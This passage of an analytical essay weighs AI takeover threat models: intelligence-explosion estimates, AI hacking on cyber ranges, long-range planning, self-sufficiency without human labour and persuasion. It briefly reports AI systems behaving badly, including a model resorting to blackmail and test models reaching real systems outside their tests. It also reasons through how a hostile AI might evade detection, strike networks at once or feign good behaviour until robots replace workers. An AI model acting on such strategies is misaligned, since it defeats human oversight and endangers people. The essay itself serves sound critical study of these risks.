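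Experimental compute probably didn't stay fixed either. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour alone quadruples, progress speeds up about 2.1-fold, but if compute quadruples too, it speeds up fourfold. Allowing for such growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This weakens the evidence that AI can speed up research without more hardware, which is what a software intelligence explosion requires.

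Ramez Naam had argued in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. One of his reasons was that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's finding weakens that reason, although a single doubling is far from a runaway process.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of compute, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher figure. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, mainly because full automation of AI research seems close. Kokotajlo also expects today's limitations, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear quickly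 once progress accelerates.

Erdil's view is less sceptical than it sounds. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden, who take the possibility very seriously, estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A takeover argument that needs three or four years of progress within months is therefore better supported than one that needs a decade's worth, which even these sympathetic researchers consider unlikely.

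### What the mathematics results show

Mathematics comes close to a pure test of thinking, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. AI did very well on this test in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. In early November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of its run. Researchers also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

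These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know, and how quickly it can advance when all the work can be done on a computer. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, points out that AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2026, one solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize, in 88 hours.

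Easy checking contributes a great deal to this success. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. The failed attempts used only some computing time. According to the Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a day because of a sign error.

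An AI that designed machines and succeeded at the same rate would need about eleven attempts on average to get one that worked. If each design took a month to build and test, that would take almost a year. The AI could test several designs at once, but it would need more equipment, would be easier to notice, and could not use the results of one test to improve the other designs in the batch.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discuss how it can take a century to establish the value of a conceptual breakthrough. Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a famous problem without any such ability. This is a fair answer for takeover arguments, which need an AI that can reach particular goals, not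 one that deepens human understanding.

Patel's main reason for expecting superintelligence by 2030 is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. AI companies mostly care whether a new method works, not why. They make progress by persistently trying ideas and combining them with ideas from neighbouring fields, and they can score the results. One critic replied that most of the difficulty lies in choosing what to measure, because an AI will find ways to score well without becoming more capable. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes several measures that seem hard to cheat, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

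These measures would let AI systems judge their own work, but they don't remove the compute bottleneck. Checking a proof takes very little computing power, whereas testing a new training method means training a model with it. AI research is therefore somewhere between mathematics and the physical sciences. The mathematics results are strong evidence that research labour could become extremely plentiful, but we can't use them to estimate the elasticity, because mathematics needs little besides labour.

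### Fodor's case about physical technology

Fodor's 2022 critique concerns science and engineering, which also need laboratories, materials and time. Fodor notes that the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without any clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. Independent researchers also often make the same discovery at about the same time. Fodor takes this to mean that discovery tends to be limited by the need for earlier ideas and better measurements, not by the number or ability of scientists.

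Both observations have other explanations. Many of the extra papers may contribute little, and keeping the same pace may have required more research as ideas became harder to find. Copies of an AI could also discuss ideas and build on one another's work much faster than people do, so they might produce the earlier ideas quickly. The history is still a good reason not to assume that a thousand times more thinking means a thousand times more progress.

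Fodor's argument about development times is stronger. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. New technology requires precise manufacturing equipment, particular materials, repeated testing and know-how that engineers gain only by making things. Fodor concludes that even a very capable AI would probably need years to design and build something as novel as a molecular-scale factory, and that secrecy would make the project harder.

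The F-35 figure includes a lot of time that an AI might save, such as time spent on design, budgets and negotiations between governments. If these took up two-thirds of the fifteen years and became instantaneous, the project would still take five years. If they took up nine-tenths, it would take eighteen months. Organisations in a hurry have sometimes been much quicker. In 1943 Lockheed designed and built the prototype of its first jet fighter in 143 days, though it used known methods, an existing factory and an engine already developed in Britain.

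The COVID-19 vaccines show even more clearly that designing something can be much faster than testing it. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after researchers published the virus's genome, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between. A hostile AI wouldn't care about safety, but Fodor points out that it would still want to know that its invention worked, especially if it expected to get only one attempt.

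Fodor also rejects the comparison with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed the best human Go players after about a day of playing against itself. Go has exact rules, so every practice game gave the program accurate information about what wins. An AI scientist can't "research against itself" in the same way, because its beliefs about chemistry or biology might be wrong, and arguing with copies that share those beliefs won't correct them.

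### The limits of simulation

An AI could avoid many experiments if it could simulate them accurately enough. The laws that govern ordinary matter are well known, so in principle a computer could predict how a new molecule or material will behave. In practice, an exact calculation is impossible even for a molecule as small as glucose, which has 96 electrons. Suppose a computer describes where one electron might be with a grid of ten points in each of three directions, which takes 1,000 numbers. Because electrons influence one another, two of them require 1,000 × 1,000 numbers, and 30 require 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

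Scientists therefore use approximations, which can be very good for some purposes and poor for others. For example, standard methods predict that the band gap of silicon, which determines how it conducts electricity, is a little over half its true value. In *Bandgaps, brains, and bioweapons* (2023), the blogger titotal, who works in computational physics, argues that an AI would face the same obstacle, because greater intelligence doesn't make the exact calculation feasible. The AI could invent better approximations, but it would have to compare them with experiments to know where to trust them.

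Chaos also limits prediction, because in a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences at the start grow until they determine the outcome. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates this with a pinball machine, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce. Someone who knew the position to within the width of an atom couldn't predict the ball's path after about 12 bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, since four bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 625 (5⁴). More intelligence wouldn't help, because the measurements don't contain the missing information.

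This argument is strong against plans that depend on predicting a long chain of events, such as the course of a war or a political crisis, but much weaker against technology. Engineers avoid chaotic designs where they can and correct for chaos where they can't. A pilot, for example, can land an aeroplane without predicting every gust of wind. An AI with sensors and quick reactions could also manage without long-range predictions, but it would have to operate in the world to do so.

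### Yudkowsky's case for needing few experiments

Yudkowsky argues that people greatly underestimate how much a better thinker could learn from the same evidence. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* imagines a world of brilliant people who receive a series of signals from outside their universe. They think so much faster than the senders that they have ages to study each signal. They work out the senders' physics from very little data and eventually use that knowledge to take control of the senders' world. The senders stand for humanity, and the people studying the signals stand for an AI. The story also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

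Thinking of a theory is much easier than showing that it is right. For an apple falling on Earth, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by about one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. An AI might list both theories after three frames of video, along with a great many false ones that fit equally well. To choose between them, it would need observations for which their predictions differ measurably. However, an AI that has read the scientific literature would already have the results of centuries of experiments, and human scientists have probably missed some of what those results imply.

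The more defensible version of Yudkowsky's argument is that a better thinker needs fewer experiments. Suppose one of a million possible designs works. Testing them one at a time would take half a million tests on average. If each experiment could rule out half of the remaining designs, 20 would be enough, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Real experiments are rarely so informative, but the example shows that choosing them well can greatly reduce the number needed. Even so, if each of the 20 experiments took a month and the AI needed each result to plan the next, the work would take 20 months.

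AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is the best example of computation replacing experiments. Determining a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods do, and it has since produced predictions for more than 200 million proteins. It found patterns in known structures, so it didn't have to solve the impossible calculation described above. The difficulty of exact simulation therefore didn't mean that a computer couldn't predict protein shapes.

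AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 that scientists had determined by experiment over half a century. Its success therefore supports the claim that AI can extract far more from existing data than people can, but it is little evidence about fields without such data. Researchers also can't tell from a protein's shape alone what the protein will do in a living body, which is why new medicines still go through years of trials.

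Yudkowsky's best-known takeover scenario demands much more. In outline, an AI designs molecules and gets an unsuspecting person to make them. The molecules build more capable microscopic machines, which copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Such machines would let an AI do without factories and long supply chains, so the scenario removes most of the practical obstacles that Fodor describes. It requires three things to be true:

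- Machines of this kind are possible.
- An AI could design them with very few experiments.
- It could make them before anyone noticed and intervened.

Living cells are good evidence for part of the first claim, since they are microscopic machines that copy themselves from ordinary materials. It is less clear that anyone could build much tougher or more controllable ones. The argument depends most on the second claim, which has the least support. Evolution reached its designs through billions of years of trial and error. AlphaFold learned from data on known proteins, but nobody has such data on artificial machines of this type. An AI could run its own experiments, but they would take time and make the third claim harder to support.

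Yudkowsky presents the scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so showing that this plan would fail doesn't show that every other plan would. That defence still leaves the premise without any direct evidence. The scenario will seem plausible to readers who already expect a superintelligence to find a way around nearly any physical obstacle, but it gives other readers no reason to expect this.

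### Laboratories run by AI

AI can also speed up experiments instead of replacing them. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which AI chose the recipes and robots mixed and heated the powders. In 17 days it reportedly made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the lab hadn't made any new materials, in many cases because the software had mistaken known compounds for new ones. Checking the results took difficult scientific judgement, unlike checking a proof, which a computer can do with near certainty.

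A later project had the more easily measured goal of making a common method of producing proteins cheaper. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds, it designed tens of thousands of reaction mixtures, learned from the results and cut the cost by about 40%. This is an advance in a physical science, and AI made most of the experimental decisions. But GPT-5 improved a known method, and it relied on robots to carry out a huge number of experiments rather than working out the answer in advance.

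Automated laboratories therefore increase both inputs to the production function, *C* as well as *L*. If AI systems could build and run as many laboratories as they needed, the elasticity would matter much less, because neither input would be scarce. For now, people build these laboratories, supply their materials and can see what they are making. Some experiments would remain slow even with unlimited equipment, because cells take time to grow, metals take time to wear out, and testing how a machine performs after a year of use takes a year.

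## Hacking, long-range planning and survival without human labour

An AI that couldn't quickly invent new technology might still take control of existing technology. Power stations, banks, factories and communications depend on computers, so takeover scenarios usually include hacking. They also tend to assume that the AI can follow a plan for months or years while people try to stop it. If the AI gets rid of people, it has to keep its own hardware running without them.

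### Finding flaws and breaking in

The claim that an AI "could hack anything" may mean that it can find flaws in software, carry out a whole intrusion by itself, or keep control of many systems while their owners try to get them back. A takeover that relied on hacking would need the third ability, for which there is the least evidence.

AI is already very good at finding software flaws. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic says the model can also turn "zero-day" flaws, which a program's makers don't yet know about, into working attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October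 2026 alone.

AISI tests whole intrusions on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that simulated a small, weakly defended company, where AISI had deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range with stronger defences and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

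AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. The successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and made their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. At that price, attacking 10,000 similar networks would cost about $1.7 million, which a successful criminal group could afford.

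Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. A configuration mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended, so they effectively started with a foothold inside the network, though without any passwords. The network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users. For takeover arguments, the most important limit is that Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security team to notice the intruder and respond.

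AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Both Astra models succeeded every time, so the tests did not establish how much harder a network they could have beaten. OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra in the highest category of its cyber risk scale, and AISI says its results support that rating.

### What attackers have done with AI

On 24 November 2026, a week before AISI published its results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents were also easy to detect, although the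 NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that models can do original security research. One explanation is that the attackers were mostly using cheap open models or illegally resold access, while AISI tested the strongest models without their safeguards. Attackers also had little need for originality, since someone who can get in with a password a company has left exposed has no reason to spend 15 hours looking for a new flaw. The NCSC's November finding is therefore good evidence of how people were using AI at the time, but not of the limit of what AI can do. On 1 December the agency responded to the newer evidence with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

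During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents show that a takeover attempt might not need sophisticated hacking at the start, but they are weak evidence that it could succeed against the best-defended targets.

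### Keeping control of many systems

There is much less evidence about what happens when defenders respond. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes a test in which an automated defender closed off parts of a network and changed its rules during the attack. The AI attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. Alias Robotics sells security products, so it has an interest in this result. But an active defender probably makes some difference, so the 12 successes out of 12 on Zero Energy may not carry over to a network that is actively defended.

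An AI that breaks into many systems also gives people many chances to discover it. Suppose it is hiding in 1,000 networks, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per day of noticing it. The chance that nobody notices is about 37% for one day and less than 0.1% for a week. One discovery wouldn't necessarily expose the rest, but victims can share the details of an intrusion so that others know what to look for.

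An AI that needed the networks for only an hour would have about a 4% chance of discovery beforehand, so it might prefer to strike everywhere at once. That could do enormous damage, but it wouldn't by itself give the AI control. Owners can disconnect machines, restore them from backups and operate some equipment by hand, and armed forces keep many of their most sensitive systems off the internet. To turn a brief attack into a takeover, the AI would have to use that hour to gain something people couldn't take back, or do so much harm that they could no longer organise a response.

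### Why better hacking also helps people repair software

An AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the program's maintainers. Maintainers have some advantages, since they can search before they release the software, they usually have the full source code, and a single fix can protect everyone who installs it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how defenders can also use AI to investigate threats and automate their response to attacks.

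A simple model shows whether attackers or defenders benefit as tools for finding software flaws improve. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use, on average | Chance that they can use at least one |
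|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | About 10% |

Equal progress by attackers and defenders helps attackers at first, but it eventually helps defenders, because hardly any flaws are left to exploit. If both sides use similar tools and find the same flaws, attackers do even worse than the table shows.

In practice, the defenders' advantage is smaller. Many organisations install fixes late or not at all, and attackers can study a published fix to work out how to attack machines without it. Programmers also keep adding new flaws. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker usually doesn't mind if an AI agent breaks something by mistake, but a hospital can't let one experiment on its live network.

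Fixing software flaws also doesn't stop people from giving away passwords. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI suggests that if both sides can find flaws equally well, the advantage will shift to areas such as niche skills, attacks on physical machinery and help from insiders. A hostile AI might then depend more on persuasion to get into the most important systems.

### Barak and Edelman's argument about long-range planning

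The planning premise is that an AI could carry out a strategy lasting months or years and involving many people and organisations better than its opponents could counter it. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at many technical tasks, including hacking, but doubt that it will have a large advantage at long-range strategy.

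Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones mainly by how easily someone can judge the result. A person can test a piece of software or a bridge design when it is finished, but can't be confident that a company's ten-year strategy is good until the company has tried it. An AI with long-term goals would face humans equipped with powerful short-term AI, so Barak and Edelman compare a firm run entirely by AI with one run by a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage.

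One of their reasons is that extra intelligence helps less as plans reach further ahead. Sophisticated weather models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but the advantage disappears over longer periods. They expect the same in business and politics, where plans depend on many people who are hard to predict, so an elaborate strategy that relied on foreseeing each person's response would soon go wrong.

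Another reason is that an AI learning by trial and error needs some successes to learn from. If each step had a 5% chance of ruining the attempt, about 36% of 20-step attempts would succeed, but fewer than one in 28,000 of 200-step attempts would. A chess program, by contrast, can return to an earlier position and try something else.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average as young men, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But in the same data, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 for the smallest firms to 0.85 for the largest. This pattern is consistent with intelligence being useful for leadership,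 and the data doesn't cover minds far outside the human range.

Like the argument from chaos, their point about unpredictability is strongest against plans that depend on predicting distant events, and weaker against an AI that accumulates money, computing power and access and then waits for an opportunity. One reader also noted that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so showing that most would fail isn't enough.

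Human help may also become less valuable as AI improves. Barak and Edelman note that teams of humans and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but the programs are now so strong that the human partner is probably superfluous. The example shows that a human with an AI adviser can at first outperform the AI alone and later add nothing to it. It doesn't refute Barak and Edelman's argument, because they don't consider chess a long-term task.

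Barak and Edelman's argument also depends on those advisers being loyal. They expect short-term systems to have no goal of taking over, but acknowledge in a footnote that training an AI on short tasks might accidentally give it long-term goals.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model might finish it much faster. The Decoder reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Developers have released stronger models since then.

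The interval is wide partly because METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that most tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, and that METR must build much longer ones. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in a test, researchers can tell that its horizon is long but can't measure it precisely.

These results weaken one part of Barak and Edelman's case. They wrote that trial-and-error training had achieved very little outside games and similarly simple settings. Developers have since used it to train models that complete long programming tasks, so the difficulty of learning from rare successes was less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2022.

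The main part of their case is still largely untested. METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with a clear goal and a checkable result, such as repairing a program so that it passes a set of tests. Barak and Edelman count such work as short-term even if it takes a person several days. Gaining lasting influence over a government ministry, by contrast, has no agreed measure of success. Officials may react by changing the rules or investigating, a serious mistake may be impossible to undo, and even after a year it may be unclear whether the strategy worked or the planner was lucky. Zero Energy required much more exploration than an ordinary programming task, but it too had a definite goal and no human opponent.

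Clark describes another result that fits this pattern in *Import AI 462*. The startup Recursive built an automated system that set records in three AI research tasks, including training a small language model as fast as possible. Recursive says its system does best when a goal is well defined, measurable and quick to evaluate many times.

Extending the trend in task length gives only a rough guide to strategic ability. A project that would take one person two years involves about 4,000 hours of work, which is 250 times METR's estimate of the task length at which Mythos Preview succeeds half the time. If that length doubled every six months, it would reach 4,000 hours in about four years. Even then, the measurement would cover only projects like those in the test, and a 50% success rate might be too low if failure would be disastrous for the AI.

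An AI could divide much of its takeover plan into short tasks with visible results, such as earning money, breaking into networks and writing to potential helpers. If it did these tasks far better than people, it might succeed with a fairly ordinary strategy.

Researchers could test Barak and Edelman's thought experiment by giving several small companies the same starting money, with AI in full charge of some and people with AI advisers in charge of the others. The companies would compete for the same customers for a year or more. If the AI-run companies consistently won, that would be much better evidence for the planning premise than success at a longer programming task, though it would not show whether AI could out-plan people who were trying to switch it off.

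### What an AI needs to survive without people

Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing their own population without any physical or mental work from humans. RAND's requirements for human extinction include a weaker version, that the AI can survive and operate without human maintainers. An AI that killed everyone before it could survive alone would soon destroy itself as well.

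How long an AI could survive without human labour depends on what breaks first. Many data centres have backup generators with enough fuel for about a day, so an AI that lost the electricity grid would have very little time. Failed pumps, cables and cooling systems would become a problem over the following weeks and months. Chips last longer. If 10% failed each year and nobody made any more, half would still work after about six and a half years. At the same failure rate, an AI that could manage with 1% of its original chips might have enough for more than 40 years.

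The AI would therefore need control of electricity and repair immediately, but might have years to learn to make chips. It would need that time because the most advanced chip-making machines each contain more than 100,000 parts from a worldwide network of suppliers. An AI could use older, simpler chips, but even those require very pure materials and precise equipment.

In a 2026 interview in *Asterisk*, which Clark summarises, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed about how hard this would be. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because much of what the workers knew had never been written down. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems in these skills, because automating the work is profitable, and that AI might also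 become good at working out unfamiliar processes by experimenting. Her first point assumes that people automate the industry before the takeover. If they didn't, the AI would have to learn the processes by experimenting.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20.

Robots do well at repetitive work in places designed for them. FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer, has for years run a factory where robots build other robots and can work unattended for up to 30 days. But people designed that factory, supply its materials and deal with unusual faults. Repair is harder to automate than assembly, since a robot may have to find an unfamiliar problem in a cramped space, remove damaged parts without breaking others and improvise when the right part isn't available. Cotra said better robotic hands and faster production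 of humanoid robots would be signs that self-sufficient AI was coming soon. Lee would look at how many robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Neither thinks robots can yet keep an industrial economy running by themselves.

### Keeping people at work

An AI that still needed human labour could take control and keep people working by paying them, threatening them or governing through human officials. Conquerors have often done this. During the Second World War, workers in occupied France kept the railways and power stations running, and many factories produced goods for Germany. Most people need wages and electricity whoever is in charge, so they may keep working even under a government they hate.

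This reply replaces one assumed capability with others. In the Dutch example, Germany had an army on the spot, and an AI would need some equivalent. It would also have to detect sabotage by people who understood the machines better than its other helpers. As long as it depended on human workers, they could in principle defeat it by collectively refusing to work. But that would be hard to organise if the AI controlled their communications, and losing electricity would hurt them too.

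The AI could instead behave well until people had built enough robots to replace human labour. It might not need to encourage this, because companies want cheaper labour and armies want machines that can fight without risking soldiers. But waiting longer would give people more time to discover its intentions.

The lack of capable robots is therefore a strong objection to a scenario in which AI kills everyone next year, but a much weaker one if AI gains control first and replaces human workers later. Even if Lee is right that self-sufficient AI is about 50 years away, an AI could take over sooner, though people would keep some power to resist until it no longer needed their labour.

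## Who has to prove what

Cotra's and Lee's estimates of when AI could do without human labour are decades apart, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Most capability premises likewise have some evidence behind them, but not enough to settle them. People therefore also argue about who has to supply the evidence (the burden of proof) and how strong it has to be (the standard of proof).

Near-irresistible persuasion is a good premise for comparing these standards. It is the claim that an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything, even people determined to refuse. Nobody has demonstrated this ability, but AI has out-persuaded elite debaters and professional fundraisers, so there is some relevant evidence to judge.

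### Whether the claim is extraordinary

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason magazine's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls their thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence and criticizes them for offering thought experiments instead.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes this demand more precise. It multiplies the odds someone gave a claim beforehand by how much likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who initially gives near-irresistible persuasion a 1 in 1,000 chance needs evidence about a thousand times likelier if the claim is true before they should think it as likely as not. For someone who starts at 1 in 10, evidence nine times likelier is enough.

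Suppose both people read that an AI increased donations more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. They agree that this result is twice as likely if near-irresistible persuasion is possible as if it isn't. The first person's estimate that it is possible rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the second's from 10% to about 18%. They interpret the experiment the same way and still disagree almost as much as before. Calling a claim extraordinary means giving it a low starting probability, and that choice needs a reason too.

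Some proponents deny that their claim is extraordinary. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a blog post, derives the danger from five "axioms": AI only gets better, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI with human values, resources are finite, and nobody can stop an AI that has become more intelligent than people. A commenter replied that every rational person thinks their conclusions follow from the evidence, so by this test nobody would consider their own claim extraordinary. The commenter also doubted the axioms, pointing out that steady improvement doesn't imply that AI will soon surpass humans. The last axiom assumes much of what a takeover argument has to show.

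A better reason for calling the claim ordinary is that AI doesn't seem to be limited to human ability. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that no law of physics keeps machine minds below biological ones, and that aeroplanes and nuclear weapons also seemed unattainable until people built them. This was a good reason to expect AI to surpass the best human persuaders, as it since has in text conversations. It's a much weaker reason to expect near-irresistible persuasion, which depends on the listener as well as the speaker. A listener can end the conversation, ask a colleague, or decide beforehand to refuse. No human persuader has come close to overcoming all of these defences, so a low starting probability seems reasonable, although the historical evidence covers only human persuaders.

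The review in Reason also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence, as predicting and steering the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute but can't clear the traffic. If steering is part of intelligence, a highly intelligent system shapes the world by definition. Fodor made the same complaint about defining AGI to include manipulation. But the review goes too far when it says that language models can't act in the world, since by 2026 AI agents based on them were breaking into computer networks.

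### Predictions about earlier systems

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accept that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligence that already exists. They ask instead that any theory about future systems also make checkable predictions about earlier ones. They were responding to critics of their company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make the standard a bad one.

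Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI will develop alien motives, not the claim that it will be powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is distinctly human, so it supports the opposite conclusion. They compare the idea that friendly AI systems are hiding murderous motives to the suspicion that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to work is trying to poison everyone, which could be true but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

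This standard suits persuasion even better than motives, because an AI can hide a motive, but researchers can see whether someone has changed their mind or handed over money. If near-irresistible persuasion is coming, we might expect each generation of models to succeed more often with people who have strong reasons to refuse. We might also expect AI to keep its advantage over experts when it has to write as slowly and briefly as they do. Nobody has properly tested the first prediction. The second has failed so far, since AI lost its lead over coached debaters under those conditions, although a later model could do better.

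One possible reply is that the ability will appear only above some threshold, so weaker systems can't provide much evidence about it. A commenter on the essay argued that dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivial to counter, until systems are very capable. The commenter also said that when researchers do produce such behaviour experimentally, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. That complaint is reasonable, and critics could answer it by saying in advance which results would change their minds.

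Proponents who rely on a threshold to dismiss the failures of today's models can't then cite the victory over the canvassers as support. If today's models are just as likely to fail a test whether or not the premise is true, they are also just as likely to pass it, so neither result is evidence about the premise.

Sceptics should make predictions too. Narayanan and Kapoor made one about persuasion, and the donation experiment has made it less plausible. Someone who says only that persuasion "has limits", without saying roughly where, has made a claim as hard to test as the one they criticise.

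### A separate argument for each step

Sienicki and Sienicki ask for more than a testable theory. They divide one kind of catastrophe into steps: something dangerous involving AI has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, interventions fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people can't recover. They require a separate empirical or theoretical argument for each transition. They don't estimate the probability of extinction, and they stress that blocking one route to catastrophe leaves others to examine.

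An argument that relies on persuasion alone falls well short of this standard. Even an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would have to reach people with enough authority to give it what it wanted. It would also need their subordinates to carry out the orders, and it would have to keep anyone from reversing the decision once the effect wore off. A general who had agreed to hand over an arsenal would still need officers to obey. The AI might persuade the officers as well, but it would have to reach them before any of them raised the alarm.

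The more likely someone says takeover is, the more support their argument needs. Anyone who says takeover is nearly certain needs strong support for every step, or so many alternative routes to takeover that the weak steps don't matter. Someone who says there is a 5% chance can be quite unsure about several steps.

### What a review of 81 papers found

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, studied how academic papers support claims about existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 entries. They removed 45 duplicates, checked the abstracts of the other 188 and selected 110 papers for full assessment. They then excluded 29 that didn't meet their criteria, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

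The reviewers found many bold claims with little support. Papers often measured AI against humans and treated success at games or benchmarks as evidence of general ability. A considerable share discussed consciousness or sentience, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire it. Papers very often calculated dates and probabilities, and the reviewers think such numbers make speculation look precise. Almost no paper discussed the economic, material and political conditions on which AI development depends. One exception is Thorstad, who points to limits on hardware and other resources. Thorstad also demands "extraordinary evidence" for the claim that AI will keep improving rapidly until it exceeds humans by as much as humans exceed mice.

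Bareis and colleagues turn these findings into questions for readers. One is whether an author justifies claims about AI's progress by its success in closed-world games and tests. For the persuasion premise, this is a reason not to infer power over governments from 14-minute debates with strangers. Another is whether the author considers economic, material and political factors. Anyone arguing from persuasion would then have to explain how the AI gets access to officials and how rival leaders, employers and security services would respond.

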